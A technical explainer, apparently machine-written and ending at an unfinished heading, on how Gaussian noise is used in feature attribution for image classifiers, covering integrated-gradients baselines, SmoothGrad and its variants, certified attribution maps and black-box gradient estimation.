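# Gaussian noise in feature attribution: how noise-based explanations of image classifiers find features, and where they mislead

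## Attribution maps, baselines and Gaussian noise

Feature attribution methods explain one output of a machine-learning model by dividing the credit for it among the parts of the input. For an image classifier, the result is an attribution map, which gives every pixel of one image a score meant to measure how much that pixel contributed to the classifier's score for one class. Engineers use these maps to check whether a classifier relies on the object in a picture or on something that often appears beside it. In medicine, the maps can show a doctor which marks in an image led to an automated diagnosis. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) mapped the parts of a retinal photograph that drove a network's grade for diabetic eye disease, and the high scores fell on what looked like lesions.

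Many of these methods use random noise, usually Gaussian, but for quite different purposes. The same name sometimes refers to two of these purposes.

### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels on a side has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), or 150,528 in total. Each number lies in a fixed range, such as 0 to 255 in an ordinary image file, or 0 to 1 or −1 to 1 after rescaling. A neural network passes the list through many layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to them, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer outputs one number per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest number.

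That number is the class score, or logit, written $f(x)$ for an image $x$. To get probabilities, the classifier puts the scores of all classes through the softmax function:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

It matters whether a map explains a class's score or its probability. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives "dog" a score of 5 and "cat" a score of 3, so the probability of "dog" is 0.88. If a change to the image lowers the cat score to 1, the probability of "dog" rises to 0.98, although the dog score has not changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the class score because a class's probability can rise when only the other classes' scores fall. This practice is common but not universal, and Sundararajan and colleagues defined their method for outputs between 0 and 1.

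### The gradient map and saturation

In a linear classifier with class score $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b$, pixel $i$ contributes $w_ix_i$ to the score. Deep networks are far from linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates them. The weights of that function are the partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which form the gradient map. Each entry is the rate at which the class score changes for a tiny change in one pixel value. The map takes little compute, since a single backward pass through the network yields every entry.

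A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, which have to be merged into one score. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest of the three in absolute value, while others add them up. A signed map keeps the sign of each score, and an absolute map discards it. The choice matters because, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad*, a dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients where a white ball on a dark background has positive ones, though both count as evidence for "ball". They found absolute maps clearer on photographs, but the sign is worth keeping for handwritten digits, which are always white in the standard dataset.

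The gradient map has a more basic fault, which Sundararajan and colleagues show with a function of one variable:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

This function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero because the function has saturated, meaning that small changes in $x$ no longer change the output. A gradient map would therefore give $x$ an attribution of zero, even though $x$ is the only input and moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

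Real classifiers behave similarly. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) tracks the output of Inception V4, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, as an image fades in from a baseline. The output for the correct class rises early and has flattened by the time the full image appears. The gradient at the full image is therefore a poor guide to what produced the score.

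### Integrated gradients and completeness

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, gets round saturation by collecting gradients along the whole way from "nothing" to the image. It needs a baseline $x'$, a reference image that stands for "no information". It then follows the straight line from $x'$ to $x$ and gives pixel $i$ the score

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

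Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is the change in the pixel's value from the baseline to the image. In the one-variable example with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 1/2 and the input changes by 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the rise in the output.

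The match is no accident. Write $g(\alpha)$ for the class score at the point $\alpha$ along the line. By the chain rule, the slope of $g$ is the sum over all pixels of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the partial derivative at that point. Integrating the slope from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0)$, and so

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

This property, called completeness, means that the attributions sum to the class score of the image minus the class score of the baseline. It also helps check the calculation, because a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. If the attributions do not add up to the difference in class scores, there were too few steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of that difference.

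Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each variable 1/2. From the baseline (1, 0), it gives the first variable 0 and the second 1. Both results are correct and satisfy completeness, but they differ because they compare the same output with different baselines. A map published without its baseline is therefore hard to interpret.

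### Why black pixels get no credit from a black baseline

For photographs, the usual baseline is an all-black image. It was the original choice, and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, late 2026) still described it as standard practice. The intuitive argument for it is that a black image contains no objects. Sundararajan and colleagues noted that an image of pure noise also contains none, but that black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

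The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ causes the problem. If a pixel and the baseline are both black, the factor is zero and so is the attribution, however steep the gradients along the path. A killer whale's black skin therefore gets no attribution for the label "killer whale". Dark grey pixels get only a little more, because the factor is small when a pixel is close to black. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) calls this problem baseline blindness and gives the example of a ski mask, whose dark fabric nearly vanishes from the map.

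Giving zero attribution to a pixel that equals the baseline makes sense if the baseline really represents absence, but objects can also be black. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives a medical example in which a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's reading is 0 and the baseline is all zeros, the reading gets zero attribution even though it would be fatal.

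Using another constant colour does not help much, because a white baseline misses white pixels and a grey one misses grey pixels. The choice of baseline still has large effects on measured quality. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a test of integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet images with the network ResNet-18, using DiffID, a score based on inserting and deleting the pixels that a map ranks highest. An all-zero baseline scored 0.156, the average colour 0.272 and a blurred copy of the image 0.304. A test with one network and one metric is too limited to show which baseline is best, but changing only the baseline almost doubled the score. A baseline of random noise is attractive because it has no single colour to miss.

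### Gaussian noise, the noise level and clipping

To make independent Gaussian pixel noise, a computer independently draws a number for each colour channel of each pixel from the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The noise looks like grain when added to a photograph and like the static of an untuned television on its own. Any shape a viewer sees in the noise alone is there by chance.

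The standard deviation σ is the noise level. About 68 per cent of draws fall within one σ of zero and about 95 per cent within two. The effect of a given σ depends on the pixel range. Noise with σ = 1 is invisible on a scale from 0 to 255 but overwhelms the image on a scale from 0 to 1. Smilkov and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by stating σ as a share of the range, so a level of 20 per cent is 51 on the 0-to-255 scale and 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1.

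Adding noise pushes some pixel values out of the valid range. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured this on 1,000 ImageNet images, with 50 noisy copies of each and a noise level of 20 per cent. On average, 12.62 per cent of pixel values ended up out of range, and every image had some. A network will still compute a class score for an image with pixels brighter than white, but it was not trained on such pixels, so there is little reason to trust the result. Zhou and colleagues think these values cause much of the graininess that remains in maps after averaging, which is their interpretation, although the count itself is solid.

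The common remedy is clipping, which sets every value above the range to its maximum and every value below it to its minimum. Half of the noise draws for a white pixel would make it brighter still, and clipping cancels all of those, so the pixel's average over many noisy copies drops by about 0.4σ. Black pixels become lighter by the same amount. Clipped noise therefore lowers the contrast of the average image, whereas unclipped noise does not change the average. Clipping has a stronger effect on pure noise. With σ = 1 and a range from −1 to 1, it sets about 32 per cent of values to one of the two limits.

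Truncation, which people confuse with clipping, limits the distribution itself to the valid range, for instance by redrawing any value that falls outside. As σ grows, truncated noise approaches a uniform spread over all brightness levels, while clipped noise approaches a pattern of only minimum and maximum values. Smilkov and colleagues' published formula for their method includes neither step. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the same method and adds that the noisy copies should stay between 0 and 1. Two implementations of the method at the same noise level may therefore give the classifier different images.

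### Five uses of noise

Attribution research and related fields use Gaussian noise in at least five ways. In all of them, the classifier and the noise level stay fixed.

| Use of the noise | What else stays fixed | What the method averages |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the image, with gradients computed | The image and the class | The gradient maps of the noisy copies |
| Added to the image, with only outputs recorded | The image and the class | The noise patterns, each weighted by the class score it produced |
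| Drawn as the baseline | The image and the class | The integrated-gradients maps, one for each baseline drawn (a single draw leaves nothing to average) |
| Put in place of a region | The pixels outside the region and the class | The class scores under different noise fillings, for comparison with the intact image |
| Shown alone | Nothing, since there is no image to explain | The noise patterns that the classifier assigned to a class, usually less the average of the others |

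SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, which requires access to the network's internals. Recording only the classifier's outputs doesn't require that access, so it also works on a classifier that someone else runs as a web service. Replacing a region with noise derives from a simpler experiment in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), which covered parts of an image and measured how the output changed. Noise is one of several possible coverings. Showing the classifier noise alone gives an estimate of the pattern it associates with a class, but not an attribution map of any particular picture.

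Papers use the phrase "Gaussian baseline" in more than one of these ways. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* it means the image being explained plus Gaussian noise, truncated to the pixel range. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) uses it in the same sense, with σ = 1. Kavak and Wachinger use it to mean noise drawn independently of the image and clipped to the range from −1 to 1, and Myana and colleagues likewise mean standard normal noise. The blurred baseline in the DiffID comparison is called "Gaussian-blurred", but this refers to the shape of the blur, which involves no randomness.

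The noisy copy is called an image-centred baseline, and the unrelated static is called an independent noise baseline. They lead to different values of the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ in the formula for integrated gradients. If the baseline is $x + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise, the factor becomes $-\varepsilon_i$ and no longer includes the pixel's own colour. If the baseline is unrelated noise $z$, the factor is $x_i - z_i$, which still includes the colour. At a low noise level, the image-centred baseline also still shows the object, which makes it an odd way to represent "no information".

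## Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image

SmoothGrad is the best-known attribution method that uses Gaussian noise. Smilkov and colleagues proposed it in 2017 because the gradient maps of photographs look grainy, with bright specks scattered over pixels that seem unrelated to the class. Averaging the gradients of many noisy copies of the photograph removes most of the grain, so the object stands out.

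### The algorithm and its first tests

SmoothGrad needs an image $x$, a class, a noise level σ and a number of copies $n$. It then takes three steps:

1. Make $n$ copies of the image, and add fresh Gaussian noise $\varepsilon_k$ to each.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score at each noisy copy.
3. Average the $n$ gradient maps:

$$\mathrm{SG}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k)$$

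Each copy needs its own backward pass, so 50 copies take about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient map. Other attribution methods can replace the gradient in step 2, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) defines SmoothGrad in this general form. Smilkov and colleagues combined it with integrated gradients and with guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass.

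"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" tested the method on the ImageNet network Inception v3 and on a small network for handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range gave the best balance between keeping the map sharp and preserving the structure of the image, although the ideal level differed between images. Using more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference to the maps.

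*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* judged the maps by eye because there was no ground truth to compare them against. In a random sample of 200 images, the paper found SmoothGrad consistently more coherent than the plain gradient or integrated gradients. SmoothGrad helped most when the object stood against a uniform background. Guided backpropagation tended to fail on those images, though it was otherwise the sharpest method. For pictures with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, the paper subtracted the map for one class from the map for the other. SmoothGrad seemed to separate the objects best.

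This was reasonable evidence that the maps look better, but it could not show that they match what the network uses. A map's appearance also depends on how it is displayed. A few pixels have such extreme gradients that a map can look almost entirely black, so the authors capped the values at the 99th percentile.

The settings recommended in 2017 are still used. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which maps the pixels of a training image that influenced a later prediction, uses noise of 5 to 20 per cent and about 50 copies. It bases these values partly on its own visual comparisons and partly on the 2017 recommendation.

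### The gradient of a smoothed model

The average has an exact meaning. Define the smoothed model $f_\sigma$ as the function whose value at $x$ is the average class score over noisy copies of $x$:

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

If $x$ moves slightly, every noisy copy moves by the same amount. The average score therefore changes at the average of the rates at which the individual scores change:

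$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

The right-hand side is SmoothGrad with infinitely many copies. With a finite number of copies, SmoothGrad estimates this gradient. The equation holds despite the kinks in a ReLU network, because the class score has no jumps and random noise lands exactly on a kink with probability zero. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) uses separate symbols for the expected map and the sample average, which is useful because the two respond differently to the settings.

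A signed SmoothGrad map is therefore a correct gradient map of a different model. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) lists input noise among the ways to build a "smooth surrogate" for a network. The surrogate may classify images differently from the original. In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) found that noise at the recommended 10 to 20 per cent causes a significant drop in classification accuracy. Anyone who uses a SmoothGrad map to explain a prediction should first check that the smoothed model still predicts the same class.

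The identity assumes that the noisy images are not clipped. If clipping sets a pixel to the limit of its range, a tiny change in the original pixel doesn't affect the copy, so the exact gradient for that pixel in that copy is zero. An implementation that records the network's gradient at the clipped image can give that pixel a nonzero value instead.

Averaging integrated gradients over noisy copies preserves a form of completeness, although the result is not the gradient of the smoothed score. The attributions for each copy sum to $f(x+\varepsilon) - f(x')$, so on average they sum to $f_\sigma(x) - f(x')$, the smoothed score minus the baseline's score.

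A function of one variable shows what the smoothing does:

$$f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 5\cos(50x)$$

The graph is a line of slope 1 with a ripple of amplitude 0.1 and angular frequency 50. The ripple barely changes the output but dominates the gradient, which varies between −4 and 6. Averaging the gradient over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ keeps the slope of 1 and multiplies the oscillating part by $\exp(-(50\sigma)^2/2)$.

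| Noise level σ | Size of the oscillating part | Range of the averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −4 to 6 |
| 0.01 | 4.41 | −3.41 to 5.41 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.78 to 1.22 |

At σ = 0.05 the average is close to the slope of the line. Whether it is more useful than the plain gradient depends on the size of the change in $x$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 0.01 raises $f$ by 0.058, close to what the plain gradient of 6 predicts. Moving it from 0 to 1 raises $f$ by 0.97, close to what the smoothed gradient predicts.

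### Absolute, squared and variance versions

Many published maps discard the gradient's sign, and the result depends on whether they do so before or after averaging. Taking the absolute value after averaging keeps the size of the smoothed model's gradient and loses only its sign. If the absolute value is taken for each noisy copy before averaging, the map is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

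Averaging the absolute values of gradients over noisy copies can produce a map that is not the gradient of any function. For example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ has gradient $(x_2, x_1)$, so its averaged absolute map is $(h(x_2), h(x_1))$, where $h(t)$ is the average of $|t+\varepsilon|$ over Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$. If this map were a gradient, the derivative of its first component with respect to $x_2$ would equal the derivative of its second with respect to $x_1$. But these derivatives are $h'(x_2)$ and $h'(x_1)$, which differ whenever $x_1 \neq x_2$.

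Two other versions are common. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance across the noisy copies. If $g$ is the gradient for one pixel at a random noisy copy, the definition of variance links them:

$$\mathbb{E}[g^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}[g]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(g)$$

The squared version adds the gradient's variance to the square of the ordinary SmoothGrad score, so a pixel can score highly because its gradient is consistently large or unstable. Adding a second input to the rippled function shows the difference. In $f(x, y) = x + 0.1\sin(50x) + 2y$, the gradient for $y$ is always 2. The scores at σ = 0.05 are as follows.

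| Version | Score of $x$ | Score of $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Signed average | 0.78 to 1.22 | 2 |
| Average of absolute values | about 3.2 | 2 |
| Average of squares | about 13.5 | 4 |
| Variance | about 12.5 | 0 |

Raising $y$ by 1 changes the output about twice as much as raising $x$ by 1, but only the signed average ranks $y$ first. VarGrad gives $y$ a score of zero.

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) reached the same result about VarGrad in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* by expanding both methods in Taylor series. The series for VarGrad contains no first derivative, so they conclude that VarGrad does not depend on the gradient. This is right in the sense that adding a term such as $2y$ to the class score changes the gradient everywhere but does not change its variance.

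They also conclude that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient, because its series consists of the plain gradient plus higher derivatives multiplied by powers of σ. But those higher-derivative terms are what smooth the gradient. In the rippled function, adding them multiplies $5\cos(50x)$ by $1 - (50\sigma)^2/2 + (50\sigma)^4/8 - \dots$, which is the series for $\exp(-(50\sigma)^2/2)$. A ReLU network's higher derivatives are also zero away from its kinks, so their analysis has to assume a smooth function that approximates the network.

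The squared version does well on some tests, even though it gives higher scores to pixels whose gradients vary more across the noisy copies. In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) deleted pixels from ImageNet photographs in order of their scores and measured how quickly the classifier lost confidence. The squared version scored 0.157 and ordinary SmoothGrad 0.179, where lower is better. However, they ranked the pixels of the ordinary map by the negative of the signed gradient, and squaring removes the sign as well as adding the variance. Their main comparison does not include the absolute value of the smoothed gradient, which would have separated the two effects.

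### Why averaging removes the grain

Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the grain comes from "essentially meaningless local variations" in the gradient. They tested this by moving in small steps from one image to a copy with noise of σ = 0.01, which people cannot tell from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the three derivatives of the pixel they tracked changed sharply relative to the largest entry in the whole gradient. Although one pixel in one image is weak evidence, the explanation has become standard under the name "shattered gradients". *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) repeats it and attributes the shattering to nonlinear activations such as the ReLU.

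Better evidence comes from robust classifiers, which are trained to keep their predictions under small adversarial changes to the image. *SAM*, by Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, compared ordinary and robust versions of two networks on 1,735 ImageNet photographs. The robust networks' gradient maps showed the outlines of objects without averaging, and they changed much less than the ordinary networks' maps when noise was added to the image. For a picture of a goblet, the structural similarity between the maps before and after noise was 0.22 for the ordinary GoogLeNet and 0.74 for the robust one, where identical images score 1.

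If averaging works by removing local fluctuations, it should do little for a network that has few of them. Results from Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, fit this prediction. On 1,500 ImageNet photographs, they measured the share of attribution that fell inside a box around the object. SmoothGrad raised this share from 0.47 to 0.55 for an ordinary ResNet-50, but only from 0.60 to 0.62 for a robust one.

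The word "meaningless" is harder to defend, because the class score does change at the rate the gradient gives, and a person searching for a tiny change to the image that fools the network can use that rate. Smilkov and colleagues conceded that the grain might faithfully describe the network. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still treats the question as open.

#### Signal from the decision boundary

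Bykov and colleagues proposed a different mechanism. They argued that noise of 10 to 20 per cent is far more than is needed to smooth out spiky derivatives, and that the loss of accuracy shows that the noisy copies cross the decision boundary, where the network's predicted class changes. In their view, SmoothGrad works because it collects gradients from the steepest part of the classifier's output, which lies near that boundary.

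NoiseGrad adds noise to the network's weights rather than the image. It multiplies every weight by a random number with mean 1, computes a map for each altered network and averages the maps. The recommended level of weight noise reduces the network's accuracy above chance by about 5 per cent. FusionGrad adds noise to both the weights and the image, at half the usual level for each.

The test set was 256 images of handwritten digits pasted onto unrelated photographs, so the location of the evidence was known. The localisation score is the share of the highest-ranked pixels that fall within the digit's region, and the robustness score measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly.

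| Method | Localisation (higher is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Robustness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.732 | 0.341 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 | 0.059 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 | 0.022 |
| FusionGrad | 0.844 | 0.370 | 0.015 |

Most of the gain in localisation comes from adding noise at all. Moving the noise from the image to the weights adds less than 0.01, but makes a bigger difference to stability. These results don't isolate the decision boundary as the cause, because averaging over altered networks also smooths the gradient, as the paper's plots show.

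The argument itself also has a problem. A class's probability is steepest near a decision boundary, and its gradient vanishes as the probability approaches 0 or 1. But SmoothGrad usually explains the class score, which need not be steep where two classes tie.

Wang and colleagues offer some theoretical support for the boundary explanation. For a one-layer ReLU network, they prove a limit, proportional to 1/σ, on how much the smoothed gradient at an image can differ from the one at the nearest boundary. But strong smoothing makes the gradient similar everywhere, so the smoothed gradient at the image would also be close to the one at points unrelated to a boundary.

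Their experiment, which is stronger evidence, used adversarial attacks to find the nearest boundary to each image and took the gradient there. If a nearby boundary supplied the signal, this map should have scored higher than the plain gradient's. With the ordinary ResNet-50, both maps placed 0.47 of their attribution inside the object's box, compared with 0.55 for SmoothGrad. Integrating gradients from the boundary to the image gave 0.54. Combining gradients from many points seems to matter more than reaching the boundary, which favours the explanation based on local fluctuation.

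#### Speckle from random initialisation

A network starts training with random weights. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand tested how much those weights affect a network's gradient maps. They trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes, each from a different random start. The copies were almost equally accurate, at 87.4 to 89.1 per cent, but the areas highlighted in their gradient maps sometimes hardly overlapped.

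The ratio of the average map's size to the size of the variation between networks was 0.59, so the variation was about 70 per cent larger than what the networks had in common. Deeper networks had lower ratios and wider ones had higher ratios. In a separate run, fixing the initial weights raised the ratio from 0.69 to 0.83, which suggests that the random order of the training images also contributes to the variation.

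SmoothGrad does not remove this variation. When Woerl and colleagues applied it on top of integrated gradients, the ratio on the ImageNet classes fell from 0.70 to 0.68 for ResNet-18 and from 0.58 to 0.47 for the deeper ResNet-101. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs, it rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.79 and from 0.74 to 0.88, but stayed below 1. By contrast, averaging the maps of separately trained networks improves the ratio by a factor of about 5.5 with 30 networks and about 7 with 50.

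Random initialisation may therefore cause much of the speckle, but it does not explain why adding noise to the input makes a map look cleaner. Averaging over networks also has a different use from averaging over noisy inputs. It can help a scientist learn which features of a tissue sample predict a disease, but it does not suit an engineer who wants to know why one deployed network made a mistake, because that network's quirks are part of the explanation.

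#### Cleaner maps from a simple blur

A map can also improve for reasons that have little to do with better gradients. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) compares SmoothGrad with simply blurring the finished map. The test image is a grid of photographs from different classes, and the score is the share of attribution that lands in the correct cell. For integrated gradients, and for the gradient multiplied by the image, blurring usually localised significantly better than SmoothGrad and took far less computation. The exception was the gradient multiplied by the image in ResNet-18. Blurring also let some attribution leak into neighbouring cells, which lowered its score on a stricter version of the test.

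Blurring spreads each pixel's score over its neighbours and uses no information about how the network behaves near the image. Because blurring can localise as well as SmoothGrad, good localisation does not by itself show that SmoothGrad has found truer gradients. Another proposed explanation, that the noise works because it is independent from pixel to pixel, is more relevant to noise baselines.

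### How maps change with noise level and sample count

Changing the noise level changes the quantity that SmoothGrad measures. Suppose the class score contains a ripple $a\sin(kx)$. After averaging, its contribution to the gradient has size

$$a\,k\,e^{-(k\sigma)^2/2}$$

The factor $k$ comes from differentiation and amplifies fine ripples, while the exponential comes from the noise and suppresses them. Their product is largest at $k = 1/\sigma$, so SmoothGrad responds most to ripples with a wavelength of about 6σ. Mehrpanah and colleagues describe this combination as a band-pass filter, which passes one band of frequencies and weakens those above and below it. These frequencies describe how the class score varies as a pixel value changes, not how fine the detail in the picture is.

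Changing the noise level σ can reverse the ranking of two pixels even when neither map contains an error. In the two-input example, at $x = 0$, noise of σ = 0.01 gives $x$ a score of 5.41 and $y$ a score of 2. At σ = 0.05, the score of $x$ is 1.22, and $y$ ranks first.

Mehrpanah and colleagues show similar disagreements between squared maps of ResNet-50, although their formula for the squared version does not hold in this example. The formula predicts that strong noise suppresses fine ripples in the squared version too, but the ripple still adds about 12.5 to the average square at σ = 0.05, and larger noise does not change that figure. Their warning still holds, because where the plain gradient of $x$ is zero, the squared version ranks $x$ below $y$ without noise and above it at σ = 0.05.

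They suggest either choosing the noise level by a fixed rule or averaging the squared maps over many noise levels. Either method would stop users from picking whichever map looks most convincing, but neither determines which size of change users should care about.

At a fixed noise level, averaging over more copies only reduces random error. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, confirm that the error of such averages falls with the number of copies $n$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many copies. The bound on this error for gradients grows with the size of the network's weights, so no single number of copies suits every network.

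For the rippled function at σ = 0.05, the gradient at a single noisy copy has a standard deviation of about 3.5. The average gradient over 50 copies still has a typical error of 0.5, while the quantity it estimates is close to 1. With 800 copies, the error falls to about 0.13.

Bansal and colleagues found something similar in real networks. Maps made with 50 and with 800 copies may look alike, but the pixel-by-pixel difference between them was over five times as large for an ordinary ResNet-50 as for a robust one. The scores can still change beyond 50 copies even when the map looks much the same, which matters if a further test uses the exact ranking of pixels.

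They also noticed that smoothing made the ordinary network's maps more like those of the robust network, which has different weights and makes different predictions on many images. In one example, structural similarity rose from 0.52 with no smoothing to 0.67 with 50 copies and 0.74 with 800. Across the dataset, it rose by a factor of up to about 1.4. They warn that smoothing can hide real differences between classifiers. The growing similarity is less surprising given the identity for the smoothed model, because averaging over more copies brings the map closer to the gradient of a smoother function. The warning still applies to anyone who reads the map as an explanation of the original network.

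### What a certificate guarantees

Tiny changes to an image, invisible to people, can alter an attribution map drastically while the prediction stays the same. Randomised smoothing, a technique first developed for classifiers, makes it possible to prove that some parts of a map are safe from such changes. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and takes a vote among the outputs, whereas the smoothed model $f_\sigma$ averages class scores.

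Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, applied it to each pixel of a map separately. Their procedure works with any attribution method:

1. Make 100 noisy copies of the image at σ = 0.15 and compute an attribution map for each.
2. In each map, label the top K per cent of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant".
3. Certify a pixel's label if a statistical test shows, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that the pixel would receive it in more than a share τ = 0.75 of all possible noisy copies. Otherwise, leave the pixel undecided.

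A certified label will keep its majority under any change to the image whose Euclidean length is below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The reason is that changing the image by a distance $r$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $r$. In the worst case, this lowers a label's share of the vote from τ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\tau) - r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $r$ is less than $R$. With these settings, $R$ is 0.10.

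That is a small distance. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, it allows a change of 0.10 in one colour value of one pixel. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical input, it allows a change of about 0.00026 in each, or a fifteenth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. More noise gives a larger radius but, for most methods, leaves fewer pixels certified. The guarantee covers only the result of the vote, so the map of the original image without noise may still be fragile.

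One study tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. In maps computed at the level of the input pixels, almost no pixels passed the stability test for the plain gradient, guided backpropagation or integrated gradients. The most stable methods were RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the output, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network by fixed rules.

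At the network's last spatial layer, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation had the highest certification rates in ResNet-18. Yet on grids of four photographs, they located the right one no better than chance. Their maps were an almost constant grid-like pattern that noise hardly changed, and a method that returned the same map for every image would have every pixel certified. Deleting the pixels they marked made the classifier lose confidence quickly, but the grid of holes may have confused the network.

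## Estimating attributions from noise and outputs alone

SmoothGrad needs a classifier's gradients, so it can't be used on a classifier that is only accessible through a web service, or on a decision tree, which has no useful gradient. In these cases, the user can still make an attribution map by adding Gaussian noise to the image many times, recording the class score each time, and working out which pixels tended to be brighter when the score was high. With enough noisy copies, the map is the same as SmoothGrad's, but a photograph may need millions of copies.

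### Weighting the noise by the class score

The method takes three steps:

1. Add fresh Gaussian noise $\varepsilon_k$ to the image and send the noisy copy to the classifier. Each such request is a query.
2. Record the class score $f(x+\varepsilon_k)$.
3. After $n$ queries, multiply each noise pattern by its score, average the products and divide by σ²:

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{f(x+\varepsilon_k)\,\varepsilon_k}{\sigma^2}$$

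If a pixel has no effect on the score, its positive and negative noise values get the same weight on average and cancel out. If brightening a pixel raises the score, its positive noise values get more weight and its attribution is positive.

Integration by parts shows what the average measures. Write $\varphi(\varepsilon)$ for the density of the noise. Its derivative is $\partial\varphi/\partial\varepsilon_i = -(\varepsilon_i/\sigma^2)\,\varphi$, and so

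$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f(x+\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon_i}{\sigma^2}\right] = -\int f(x+\varepsilon)\,\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial\varepsilon_i}\,d\varepsilon = \int \frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon)}{\partial\varepsilon_i}\,\varphi(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x+\varepsilon)\right]$$

The boundary term vanishes because the Gaussian density shrinks faster than a ReLU network's class score can grow. The identity is Stein's lemma, and its right-hand side is the gradient of the smoothed model $f_\sigma$, which SmoothGrad also estimates. For $f(x) = x^2$, the product is $(x^2\varepsilon + 2x\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon^3)/\sigma^2$. The odd powers of $\varepsilon$ average to zero, which leaves $2x$.

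The formula also works when the output has jumps, because one can differentiate the Gaussian density instead of the score. Suppose a service returns 1 when it picks the class and 0 otherwise. The gradient of that output is zero everywhere except at the jump, so SmoothGrad would produce a blank map. The weighted noise instead estimates the gradient of the share of noisy copies that the service assigns to the class. The formula still holds if the user clips the noisy image, as long as the score is multiplied by the noise as originally drawn.

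### The same map as a linear regression

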